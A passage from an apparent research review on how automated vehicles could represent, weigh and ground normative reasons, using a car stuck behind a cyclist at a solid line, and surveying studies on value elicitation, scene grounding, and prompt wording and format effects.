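| Empty road | Overtake, 2 to 1 | Overtake, 5 to 4 |
| Vehicle approaching | Stay, 6 to 2 | Stay, 6 to 5 |
| Vehicle approaching, no solid line | Stay, 5 to 2 | Overtake, 5 to 2 |

An algorithm that counts matching verdicts has no basis for choosing between sets A and B. But on a road where the line is broken and crossing is legal, a car using set B would drive into the path of the approaching vehicle. A single verdict about such a road would reveal this problem, which more verdicts about roads with solid lines might never do. A designer should therefore look for cases in which the remaining candidates disagree and ask people about those.

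Alcaraz and colleagues drew their artificial cases at random from the network, which helps to separate one reason from another. On real roads, reasons tend to occur together. For example, highway engineers often paint solid lines where drivers can't see far ahead, so recorded drives may not show whether people were responding to the line or to the poor view. Alcaraz and colleagues also measured only whether the verdicts matched, not whether the estimated weights resembled the originals. In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana similarly says that people's behaviour alone does not reveal the layers of reasons behind it.

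### Correction with a reason attached

A judge who explains each verdict gives the designer more information. If the judge says the car should stay behind because a vehicle is approaching, the vehicle alone must outweigh the discomfort, which rules out set B without a third case. If the judge had cited the line and the vehicle together, both sets would still be possible.

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty develop this approach in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). They model it on the common law, in which courts decide one case at a time and respect earlier decisions. Each decision consists of the facts, the outcome and the reason for the outcome. It implies that this reason has priority over the opposing reasons in that case. A later judge may decide either way, as long as the new decision keeps the priorities consistent.

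Suppose one judge decides that the cyclist's discomfort justifies crossing the line on an empty road. Another judge can still rule that a car should stay behind at a blind bend, because the line and the bend together are a different reason from the line alone. Many people can contribute to the theory this way, and nobody has to write all of it in advance. But early decisions constrain later ones, so the result can depend on which case came up first and who judged it.

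Baum and colleagues bring case-based feedback to reinforcement learning. When their agent violates a moral obligation, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why. This feedback links a fact to an action, as a default rule does, so the agent can add it as a rule if it is missing and learn that it takes priority over the rule that led to the wrong action. A car that pulled out in front of a van would learn that an approaching vehicle is a reason to stay behind, and that this reason matters more than the cyclist's discomfort.

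They expect people to find the role of judge easy, because humans naturally criticise each other by giving reasons. They also propose an automated judge for early versions, which would need a moral theory of its own. Their 2024 article describes the method and leaves its evaluation to later work.

One weakness is that the judge intervenes only when the agent does something wrong. A car that stays behind the cyclist because it has mistaken a shadow for a van gets no correction if staying was the right decision. The method also depends on the quality of the judge. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions that the agent's own reasons support from actions that the actual normative reasons support. An agent that learned bad reasons from its judge could always do what its own reasons support and still act wrongly.

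### Asking the public

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect values from ordinary people in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews each participant about a particular situation and summarises what they think is worth attending to when deciding what to do. Participants then read about someone who has moved from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one value to another means that people considered the second wiser in that context.

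The researchers tested the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including one about abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often came out as the wisest, although no one had been designated as an expert. If the same happened with driving, cyclists could have more influence on questions about them without special voting rights.

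A moral graph is still far from a set of weighted reasons. It might show that people consider patience with slower road users wiser than punctuality, but that wouldn't settle whether a car may cross a double line after 24 seconds. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord et al., 2025) extends the argument to institutions and contends that preference rankings and unstructured text both make it hard to separate what people value from other signals.

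In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) use an approach called Augmented Utilitarianism to evaluate driving decisions by attributes such as harm, fairness and legality. They refine these attributes with the help of participants. Suryana and colleagues object that the test scenarios, such as brake failure, are much rarer than encounters with a slow cyclist.

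Public approval also doesn't show that a set of weights is right. Donaldson and two co-authors warn designers against deriving an "ought" from an "is", and propose combining observation with ethical reasoning. In the cyclist case, an ethical principle might forbid exposing people to risks they would reasonably reject, and a survey could help establish which risks those are. The warning also applies to experts' opinions and weights fitted to past verdicts.

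### Who may decide that a reason justifies breaking the law?

Knoks and Slavkovik complain that developers usually let humans train a system or give it feedback without asking whether the information those humans provide is suitable. The question is especially pressing when the feedback would lead a car to break the law. A manufacturer that puts sparing a cyclist discomfort above the rule against crossing a double line makes that decision for every car it sells, while a human driver who crosses the line decides only for that one occasion.

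Experts on automated vehicles know what the sensors can detect and how other traffic is likely to respond, so they can judge well whether a pass would be safe. This doesn't give them special authority over how much discomfort should count against a law. In the interviews, the one legal specialist disagreed with the six others who took a position, so a panel with more lawyers might have given a different answer.

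The experts who ranked the policymaker first argued that policymakers represent the public interest and that shared rules make traffic safe and predictable. An oncoming driver, for example, relies on the double line without knowing that a car on the other side is stuck behind a cyclist. Policymakers can also write exceptions in advance, as Britain has done for slow cycles. But they can't foresee every situation, and Suryana and colleagues ask them to allow some flexibility within fixed bounds.

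Passengers bear the delay, and in a partly automated car they can take the wheel and overtake anyway. But they would gain from the violation while the cyclist and any oncoming driver shared the danger. This is a good reason to let passengers choose only among lawful options, such as how far behind the cyclist to follow.

The researchers wrote the cyclist's aim themselves and asked experts to rank it. No one interviewed cyclists as a group about how to weigh the discomfort of having a car close behind them against the law, although cyclists know that discomfort best. Some may prefer a car that follows them to one that squeezes past. Cyclists also cannot consent to a risk on behalf of the oncoming driver.

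Regulators have the best claim to decide when a car may cross the line to pass a cyclist, because they are the only group accountable to everyone the manoeuvre puts at risk. They still need cyclists to tell them how bad close following is, and engineers to tell them how safely the car can pass. A structured reason should therefore record both whose reason it is and who set its weight, so that an inspector can tell a regulator's exception from a manufacturer's preference.

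## How can reasons be tied to what the vehicle sees?

A rule about cyclists is useful only if the car can identify which object is the cyclist and measure how long it has been following them. Grounding links a symbol to the object, region or measurement it stands for. CARE-Drive did not ground the car waiting behind, which existed only in the prompt text.

A multimodal reason would be a structured reason whose fact points to something the vehicle has sensed or stored, such as an object track (the record of one object's positions over time), a region of an image, an area of a map or a measurement. Here are two such reasons for the car behind the cyclist, with an illustrative format, identifiers and weights.

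| Field | The cyclist's discomfort | The double line |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The car has followed this cyclist closely for a long time | A solid line forbids crossing here |
| Points to | Track 17, and its box in the front camera image | Line 204 on the map |
| Measurement | Gap of 10 metres or less for 24 seconds | 0.6 metres from the left side of the car |
| Action | Ending the close follow | Crossing the line |
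| Direction and weight | For, 2 | Against, 3 |
| Whose reason | The cyclist | Lawmakers and other road users |
| Who set the weight | The regulator | The regulator |

If the cyclist turns off the road, track 17 ends and the discomfort reason lapses without anyone editing it. An inspector can also replay the video to check that track 17 was a cyclist. But a pointer, unlike a sentence, can break when tracking is interrupted. If a parked lorry briefly hides the cyclist, the tracking software may label the same person track 23 afterwards. The count of seconds then restarts at zero, although the cyclist is no more comfortable than before.

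Several existing techniques could feed records like these into a network. Researchers developed most of them to improve driving or robot control, not to represent normative reasons.

| Carrier | How it reaches the decision | What it could hold for the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Object vectors | An encoder converts lists of numbers into a form that a language model can process | Position, speed and seconds followed |
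| Scene graph | Software writes objects and their relations into the prompt | The car is close behind the cyclist |
| Mark on the image | Software draws on the camera image before the network receives it | A box or tint on the cyclist |
| Cost layer | A planner adds up the costs of the map squares on each route | A cost for crossing the line |
| Mixed prompt | Small pictures replace some of the words | "Leave room for", followed by a picture of the cyclist |

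### Object vectors

In *Driving with LLMs*, Chen, Sinavski and colleagues (2023) at the automated-driving company Wayve fed object vectors to a language model. Their simulator describes each nearby car and pedestrian as a short list of numbers, including its position, direction and speed. Another list describes points along the route, with the width of the road, the speed limit, the state of any traffic light and whether the car must give way. The last three are legal facts, and a designer could add an entry for a solid line in the same way.

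The language model, LLaMA-7B, had not been trained on such lists, so training began with captions. A program described each scene in plain sentences that gave the objects present and their distances and angles. The encoder learned to turn the numbers into vectors that let the unmodified language model produce those sentences. The researchers then trained the encoder and some added parameters in the language model on 10,000 scenes, with questions, answers and the controls chosen by an expert driving program.

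The baseline was a network with the same encoder but no language model. Adding the language model reduced the average error in acceleration and braking from 0.180 to 0.066 on a normalised scale, and the steering error from 0.111 to 0.014. However, accuracy in detecting traffic lights fell from 90% to 72%, and the average error in the distance to the light rose from 0.4 to 6.6 metres, even though the simulator had supplied exact data. An error of that size in the distance to the cyclist would turn a gap of 10 metres into one of about 3 or 17. Putting an exact fact into the input therefore doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

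The experiment can't show whether vectors are better than text or pixels, because both networks received the vectors. The language model also had extra training on 16 questions and answers per scene, and Chen and colleagues concede that the comparison may not be entirely fair. They tested the model on 1,000 fixed scenes and did not let it drive.

Newer driving models derive similar inputs from camera images as tokens, the units that a language model processes. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) trains its visual encoder to detect and track objects in three dimensions, on the grounds that models without this object-level attention can hallucinate badly in dangerous situations. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) studies a model that receives several hundred object and map tokens alongside a fixed text prompt. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous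 Driving* (2026) trains tokens reserved for other road users to encode each one's identity, geometry, motion and interactions.

These designs can also be fast. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model tokens from a bird's-eye view of the road, and the model plans a path in about 33 milliseconds, whereas GPT-4.1 took at least 4 seconds in CARE-Drive. A reason could refer to the cyclist's token in such a model. But the token is a list of learned numbers, so nobody can simply read the time spent following closely from it or change that time from 24 seconds to 5. The designer would have to supply that measurement separately.

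### Scene graphs and linked questions

A reason usually concerns a relation, such as the car being too close to the cyclist, and graphs represent relations directly. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) arranges questions and answers in a graph. The model answers questions about which objects are present, then what they will do, then which actions are safe. Each answer enters the prompt for the questions that depend on it. Finally, the model describes its intended behaviour in words and converts the description into a path.

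They trained it on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, and tested it on other nuScenes drives and on Waymo recordings from different cameras. The table shows how often it chose the right combination of speed and steering.

| Answers supplied before the behaviour decision | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 35.7% |
| Only those about safe actions | 50.4% | 34.6% |
| All | 57.5% | 39.7% |

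The answers made the model worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data, where its accuracy on speed alone rose from 43.9% to 54.3%. The model did worse with only the last step of the reasoning than with none. The method was slow, at about 6 seconds per image, and Sima and colleagues evaluated it only on recordings.

*GraphPilot* (Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada, 2025) puts scene graphs into the prompts of models that drive in the CARLA simulator. A full graph includes road users, lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and stop signs. Its links record which road users are near each other, which lane each one is in and which light controls that lane. The researchers mostly supplied the graphs during training and removed them before testing. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction.

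| Graph in the training prompts of one model, LMDrive | Driving score without a graph at test time |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| An empty graph | 44.1 |
| Road users without relations | 46.0 |
| Road users and their relations | 51.8 |
| Roads added, without lane detail | 46.2 |
| Full graph | 43.6 |

Representing relations between road users helped more than just listing the road users, although scores varied considerably between runs. Scores improved because the vehicle completed more of the route, while the infraction factor stayed at 0.86.

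The last two rows are discouraging for anyone hoping to supply reasons this way. The best graph left out lanes, lights and signs, so it would also leave out the double line. The longer prompts may simply have been harder to learn from, since a full graph in the most compact format took 437 tokens on average and the small one took 69. The finished model also drives without a graph, so an operator has no graph to edit when the law changes.

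Schmidt and colleagues also tried adding descriptions only at test time. When the descriptions covered road users and their relations, the structured formats averaged between 42.6 and 43.7, and prose with the same information averaged 41.2. The model scored 42.9 with no description, so neither helped much. The graphs came from the simulator's exact records, but a car on a real road would have to build them from imperfect detections.

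### Marks on images

Marking something on the camera image is the most literal way to point at it. *VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to control robot arms. One model works out which object the robot should handle next and where to put it. Software then draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination, and a second model receives both the marked image and the original. Average success rose from 48.8% to 53.8% on simulated kitchen tasks and by 8.3 percentage points on another benchmark. But on kitchen tasks that began with an object on a plate, it fell from 61.0% to 53.5%.

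The overall gain can't be attributed to the marks alone, because the system also split long instructions into steps. The second model was also trained to report the marks' coordinates so that it wouldn't treat the marks as noise. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that replacing a robot's instructions with gibberish barely changed its performance, which suggests that networks can learn to ignore text too.

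How the mark looks matters a great deal. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), a robot has to pick out its user's belongings. Tinting the object's exact shape beat drawing a box around it by 28 to 36 percentage points, partly because a box also encloses the background and nearby objects. A faint tint failed to guide the robot, and a strong one hid details it needed for grasping. A strong tint on a cyclist could similarly hide an arm signaling a turn.

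These marks show where something is, but not what the system should do about it. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) uses the same blue-green crosshair for every task, so only its position carries information. A robot arm can treat a marked object as the one to pick up, but a mark on a cyclist could mean "pass this", "keep away from this" or "stop following this so closely". A designer would need a code of colours or shapes to show each reason's direction and weight, and a network trained to interpret it.

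### Costs on a map

A cost layer already includes a weight. Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026), in *OVerSeeC*, create such layers for off-road vehicles from satellite images and a written request, such as one to prefer roads and trails, accept grass and avoid the baseball field. A language model lists the types of terrain and ranks them. Vision models estimate the probability that each pixel shows each type, and the language model then writes a program that computes the cost of each pixel as

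C = Σ<sub>c</sub> w<sub>c</sub> M<sub>c</sub> P<sub>c</sub>,

where w<sub>c</sub> is the weight of terrain type c, M<sub>c</sub> is 1 where the system has marked that type as present and 0 elsewhere, and P<sub>c</sub> is the estimated probability. After rescaling the costs, an ordinary search algorithm finds the cheapest route.

The program can also handle exceptions, such as preferring grass unless it borders a building. A fixed table of costs could not express this, because the weight of a consideration changes with context. And because the planner adds up the costs by a known formula, anyone can check how they affect its choice of route, which is not assured for the inputs to a learned policy.

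Rana and colleagues report that the routes were consistent with ones people drew. They compared their vision models with others that recognise only a fixed list of terrain types, so the results don't isolate the benefit of the cost layer.

A map layer suits the double line, which stays in one place. The discomfort of close following moves with the cyclist and grows with time, so the system would have to continually redraw a zone behind the cyclist and raise its penalty. Even then, the final layer would add the two reasons together and give the planner only their sum. To inspect each reason, a designer would need to keep it in a separate layer.

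### Prompts that mix words and pictures

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lets people instruct a simulated robot with sentences in which pictures replace some of the words. One example forbids a household robot to enter the room in the picture, and the benchmark includes tasks with visual constraints. Such an instruction is close to a prohibition grounded in a scene, but it has no assigned weight and includes no fact that justifies it.

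Jiang and colleagues' robot controller represented each image as separate objects and outperformed versions that processed raw pixels. On the two easier levels of the test, it did about as well with 1% of the training data as the alternatives did with 10%. All the versions received the same prompts mixing words and pictures, so the researchers did not measure what pictures add to words.

In *Interleave-VLA*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of replacing object names with cropped photographs in the instructions given to π<sub>0</sub>, an existing robot model.

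| Test | Words only | Words and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting, backgrounds and surroundings | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| New objects of a familiar type | 26.7% | 63.7% |
| New types of object | 21.0% | 53.0% |

The two versions did about equally well on the four tasks that resembled the training. The pictures helped the robot find things it might not recognise by name. A driving system could use pictures to single out one cyclist in a group, but a photograph would not reliably distinguish two riders in the same club jersey. A track number is a safer way to identify a cyclist. Fan and colleagues used their prompts to tell the robot what to do, without giving reasons for doing it.

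### Explanations and advice in driving data

Two projects come closer to reasons in driving. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the BDD-OIA dataset, built from 22,924 short clips of busy streets. Online workers labelled each clip with the actions open to the driver (moving forward, stopping or slowing, going left and going right) and with any of 21 explanations, such as "traffic light is green", "obstacle: person" and "solid line on the left".

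A network detects objects, selects the ten that seem most relevant, and outputs actions and explanations together. When trained only on actions, it scored 0.675 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. When errors in the explanations counted as much in training as errors in the actions, the score for actions rose to 0.734, and the score for going left rose from 0.419 to 0.630. Selecting relevant objects contributed less, since a version that selected ten at random still scored 0.709.

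Xu and colleagues describe objects as causing actions, as when a pedestrian crossing the road makes the car stop. Many of the explanations are also normative reasons. A solid line counts against moving left even when a driver ignores it. But in the labels, the line explains why moving left is not possible, just as an obstacle in the left lane does. The labels therefore cannot represent a case where a stronger reason to cross outweighs the line.

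The labels are less well grounded than they appear. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the dataset has no bounding boxes to link an explanation to a specific object, and shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that removing duplicates and images with missing labels left 7,946 training images, about half the original number.

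Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, used human advice as an input to a driving network. They asked people to watch 20-second clips as if they were driving instructors and describe what the driver was doing and should pay attention to. The descriptions became advice, such as "stop at the intersection" or "there is a pedestrian crossing". The network converts the advice into a vector and multiplies it by the visual features of each part of the image, so the advice can strengthen some features and weaken others.

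| Advice | Median speed error | Median steering error |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate model) | 3.98 km/h | 3.92° |
| What to do | 4.25 km/h | 3.53° |
| What to look at | 3.28 km/h | 3.78° |

Advice about what to do improved the steering and slightly worsened the speed. It was also a strong hint, because the annotators were describing what the driver in the clip had done. Advice about what to look at is closer to a normative reason. A pedestrian on the crossing counts in favour of slowing down, but the network still has to learn which action that fact favours and how strongly.

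The model that Kim and colleagues trained with advice on what to look at kept much of the benefit when it drove without advice. Its speed error was 3.55 km/h, so about 60% of the improvement over the model without advice remained. Training had apparently taught the network where to look in general.

None of these systems gives a driving policy a record that links a fact in the scene to the action it favours and includes the reason's weight and whose reason it is. Object vectors and graphs supply facts without showing which actions they favour, cost layers supply weights without separating the reasons, and BDD-OIA treats reasons as outputs. A designer could combine these parts, but no result reported here shows how well a policy would use them together.

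### Facts that no camera shows

Some reasons don't correspond to anything in the image, such as a passenger's hurry or the carsickness in an example from Kim and colleagues, "drive gently (occupant gets carsick)". That advice includes both an action and the fact that favours it, so it is closer to a normative reason than anything in their results. They expected passengers to give such advice at the start of a ride, but tested only advice about short clips.

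A record of this kind can point to its source instead of to the scene. The record of the passenger's hurry might point to a message in the car's app, with the time it arrived, so that the reason lapses when the meeting is cancelled. Nobody else can easily check whether the passenger is telling the truth, which is another argument for letting such a reason affect only the choice among lawful options.

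The legal status of a line is only partly visible. A camera can detect two solid stripes, but not the British exception for passing slow cycles. The record therefore needs to point both to the stripes and to a rule in force where the car is driving. If road workers have repainted the line since the last map update, the camera and the map will disagree, and the system needs a policy for handling the conflict.

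A network can just as easily miss how long a situation has lasted. Xu and colleagues gave theirs only the last frame of each clip, and a single frame looks the same whether the car has followed the cyclist for 2 seconds or 24. The car must get the duration from its log. Discomfort isn't visible even across many frames, so the system infers it from a threshold that researchers chose.

An empty lane also has no object to point to. "No vehicle is approaching" may mean that the sensors can see 200 metres of clear road, or that a bend hides everything beyond 40 metres. A record that points to the area of road the car has observed would distinguish the two cases. Rana and colleagues handle a similar problem cautiously by assigning the highest cost to any part of the map that their system could not classify.

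### When perception gets the fact wrong

If track 17 is really a roadside post, the record of the cyclist's discomfort will still look valid, and a logic or a weighted sum will produce the wrong answer from it even when applied correctly. *Action with Visual Primitives* (2026) criticises systems that first locate objects and then act on them, because mistakes in the first stage pass to the second.

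Multiplying each weight by the probability that the fact is true, as the map costs do to handle uncertainty, can be dangerous because missing an oncoming van is a far worse error than imagining one. In the earlier example, the reasons for overtaking had a total weight of 4, the line had a weight of 3 and an oncoming vehicle had a weight of 6. If the probability of an oncoming vehicle is p, staying behind scores 3 + 6p, which exceeds 4 only when p is greater than 1/6. The car would therefore pull out even with a 16% chance of meeting a vehicle head-on.

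The weight of 6 was high enough when the vehicle was certain to be there, but it is far too low when the vehicle is only possibly there. Raising it to 600 would reduce the acceptable probability to 1 in 600, still a poor standard for a manoeuvre that cars perform every day. A better design would forbid overtaking unless the sensors had confirmed that the road was clear for the whole distance needed, and only then weigh the other reasons.

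Developers can also train a network to handle detection errors. Jiang and colleagues randomly added false detections to their training data so that the robot would learn not to rely on every detection it received. The same method could make a driving policy less likely to brake for a cyclist who isn't there.

This conflicts with the purpose of supplying reasons. A policy that receives both the camera image and the record can compare them, and may rightly discount a recorded cyclist who isn't in the image. But it may also learn to discount correct records, especially if it can predict the training drives well enough from the image alone. A car that ignores only false records behaves the same as one that ignores all records until a true record should change the decision. Developers therefore need to train and test with both true and false records, including true ones that the image can't confirm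 or refute, such as those about the passenger's hurry or the local law.

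## How does a structured reason differ from a natural-language prompt?

A language model can read the same reason as a sentence, a formula or a data record. These forms differ in how much the author specifies and how much the model must infer. An example is the rule about the solid line on the cyclist's road, which has an exception for slow traffic.

| Form | The line as a reason |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Avoid crossing a solid line, except to get past something slow. |
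| Default rule | Solid line → stay behind. Slow cycle ∧ clear road ∧ need to cross → Out(line rule). Discomfort rule < line rule. |
| Record | Fact: line 204 is solid. Action: crossing it. Direction: against. Weight: 3. Whose reason: lawmakers and other road users. Cancelled by: cycle at 16 km/h or less, clear road, need to cross. |

| | Sentence | Default rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model decides whether "something slow" includes a tractor | Any slow cycle | Any cycle at 16 km/h or less |
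| Direction | Against crossing | For staying behind | Against crossing |
| Weight | The model decides how strong "avoid" is | Above the discomfort rule | 3 |
| Exceptions | The stated one, plus any the model infers | Only the stated one | Only the stated one |
| Object | The model works out which line | Any line that the software classes as solid | One line on the map |

Structure can also make vagueness harder to notice. Neither the rule nor the record defines "clear" or "need", and a weight of 3 means nothing without a procedure for comparing it with other weights.

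German courts have held that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort this rule into fields: the agent (driver), the main action (overtake), the method (use the oncoming lane), the condition (a solid white line), the type of norm (prohibition) and the exceptions (none). The model then wrote a clause in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules.

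The fields show that the rule forbids only one way of overtaking. But they omit the weight of the reason and whose reason it is. The clause also states an overall verdict, that overtaking is "prohibited". If another clause permitted the same manoeuvre, nothing in the format would determine which clause prevails.

### Removing, reweighting, auditing and reusing a reason

Deleting a record removes its reason from the input, but deleting a sentence from a prompt removes a reason only if no other sentence repeats the deleted one or depends on it.

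Natural-language prompts can also be modular. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that checks what programmers type before it reaches a coding assistant. A language model reads a plain-text policy and blocks passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the filter. When the researchers deleted the definition of such manipulation, the share of dangerous prompts that the filter stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points. Much of the convenience of structured reasons therefore comes from keeping them separate, which a numbered list of sentences also does.

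The two forms differ most when a weight changes. In a weighted sum, anyone can calculate the effect of raising a reason's weight from 3 to 5, but in a prompt the effect depends on the model. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using 1,248 variations on descriptions of patients who might need emergency care.

The researchers first asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they told it how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, and asked for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is ten times as serious, the model should refer any patient whose probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. They then found the threshold that best explained each model's recommendations and converted it into the ratio of seriousness it implied.

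The experiment covered seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. A driving model told that a collision is 100 times as bad as a delay might act as if the ratio were much smaller.

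Yamin and colleagues also suggest asking the model only for the probability and applying the threshold in separate software. The weight then has exactly its stated effect on the decision rule. But most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the threshold has to be fitted to expert-reviewed cases.

The form of evidence can change how much weight a model gives it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models evidence about a series of tosses and expressed the weight each model put on it as an equivalent number of observations. In three models, a summary of 64 tosses counted for 104 to 205 observations, while a record of 64 tosses counted for 23 in Qwen3-32B and 42 in Qwen3.8-27B. A driving model might likewise treat the phrase "has followed closely for 24 seconds" differently from a log of 24 separate measurements.

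An auditor can use a log of records to see which reasons the system received. With a solver, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, the auditor can also trace which of those reasons produced the verdict. If a neural network made the decision, the log covers only its input.

A formula also keeps its meaning when moved to another system, since any correct solver will return the same verdict. Prose is less portable because its effect can vary between models. Park and colleagues say in their abstract that one policy stopped 86.4% to 96.5% of dangerous prompts across four models, but their results show that it stopped only 64.1% on one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B.

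### What wording and order do to a decision

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest recent test of how wording affects moral judgements. The researchers took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, rewrote them without changing the underlying conflict, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

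Changing trivial details in a post altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since their verdicts changed 4% to 13% of the time when they judged the same post again. Retelling the post from a different point of view altered 24.3%. A structured record has no narrator, so it would avoid this particular problem.

The way the researchers asked for the verdict mattered even more. They changed whether the verdict or the explanation came first, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three procedures. This figure probably exaggerates the instability, because the models answered freely when they had no instructions, and another model had to sort their answers into five categories. Two people who checked a sample of that sorting agreed with each other only 66.1% of the time.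 But the structured procedures also agreed with each other on only 67.6% of verdicts.

Reversing a question can also reverse a model's stance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether various actions were wise, and all 16 leaned towards caution. At least 15 stayed cautious under five rewordings that kept the question's direction. Under three versions that asked whether the action was unwise or a mistake, only seven stayed cautious every time. Four reversed their stance every time, so their apparent caution was largely a preference for one answer. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should the car overtake?" and "Should the car stay behind?", and supplying the reasons as records wouldn't help, because the problem comes from how the question is worded.

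Human moral judgements also shift with wording and order, according to studies cited in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). The paper describes it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models.

### Does the format of the input matter?

Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing a prompt's spacing, separators and capital letters could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models seem less sensitive to these changes, though not uniformly.

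In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. The rules appeared as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown, which marks headings and lists with simple symbols. No format was reliably best. For most models, compliance differed by only a few percentage points between formats, but at 40 rules Gemini Flash's compliance was 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

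The number of rules mattered far more. With 10 rules, the models followed all of them in 59% to 94% of essays. With 40, the range was 9% to 31%, and with 80 it was at most 2%. These low figures can occur even when a model follows most of the rules, since one that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. Reasons also differ from rules because a good decision doesn't have to satisfy every reason. Still, a designer can't assume that a model will take account of every entry in a long list.

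Park and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prose with a structured format. They tested the same model on 927 prompts with two versions of their policy, one in plain text and one with the same content in JSON, a format that arranges data in named fields.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Dangerous prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text policy | 96.8% | 96.5% | 3.0% |
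| The same policy in JSON | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| A one-line instruction | 64.6% | 60.1% | 1.6% |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 61.4% | 59.2% | 13.8% |

They suggest that prose did better partly because models learn mostly from ordinary language. But the 6.1-point lead in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the other columns. Those percentages imply that under the plain-text policy the model missed 13 dangerous prompts and blocked 17 harmless ones, for 30 errors. Under the JSON policy it missed about 27 and blocked about 7, for 34 errors, but an accuracy of 90.7% implies about 86. The extra errors may be prompts that the model sent for human review instead of allowing or blocking them. If so, the model sent more prompts for review under the JSON policy but made only slightly more wrong decisions.

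The comparison also favours prose because the researchers improved the plain-text policy over three rounds of editing, while the JSON version had the same content but no tuning of its own. The plain text was also quite structured, with labelled sections, defined categories and 12 worked examples. Having the policy mattered much more than its format, and raised accuracy from about 65% to over 90% in both versions.

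The nearest comparison for driving is the GraphPilot experiment. Adding a scene description only at test time made little difference, whether the description was in prose or a structured format.

Requiring structured output is a separate matter from supplying structured input, and it can make a model less accurate. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for answers in JSON or a similar format substantially reduced the accuracy of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), mostly because of the request itself. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the request had almost no effect on three such models. It attributed the loss to software that forces each word to fit the format, which lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Either way, a designer can let the model reason freely first and convert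 the answer into fields afterwards, which according to Lee and colleagues recovers most of the lost accuracy.

### How accurately can models turn rules into logic?

If a language model could reliably translate traffic law into logic, designers could have the precision of logic without writing every formula by hand. Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules about the solid white line, all from German court decisions. The model translated each rule into Prolog in three ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

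| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| From a simplified, semi-formal English version, with 19 examples | 11 of 20 |
| From the ordinary English version, with 19 examples | 12 of 20 |
| From ordinary English in four guided steps, without examples | 15 of 20 |

The four-step method extracts the fields, describes the scene, writes the clause and presents everything together with a short explanation. Its advantage over direct translation could easily be chance, because the two methods differed on only five rules and the four-step method was right on four of them. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

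The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Direct translation confused "and" with "or" in a rule about lanes for going straight ahead or turning left. Another rule, which applies directly to the cyclist's road, says that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. All three methods failed on this rule, losing the link between the narrow lane and the prohibition. The model also wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without a number, turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, and didn't consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

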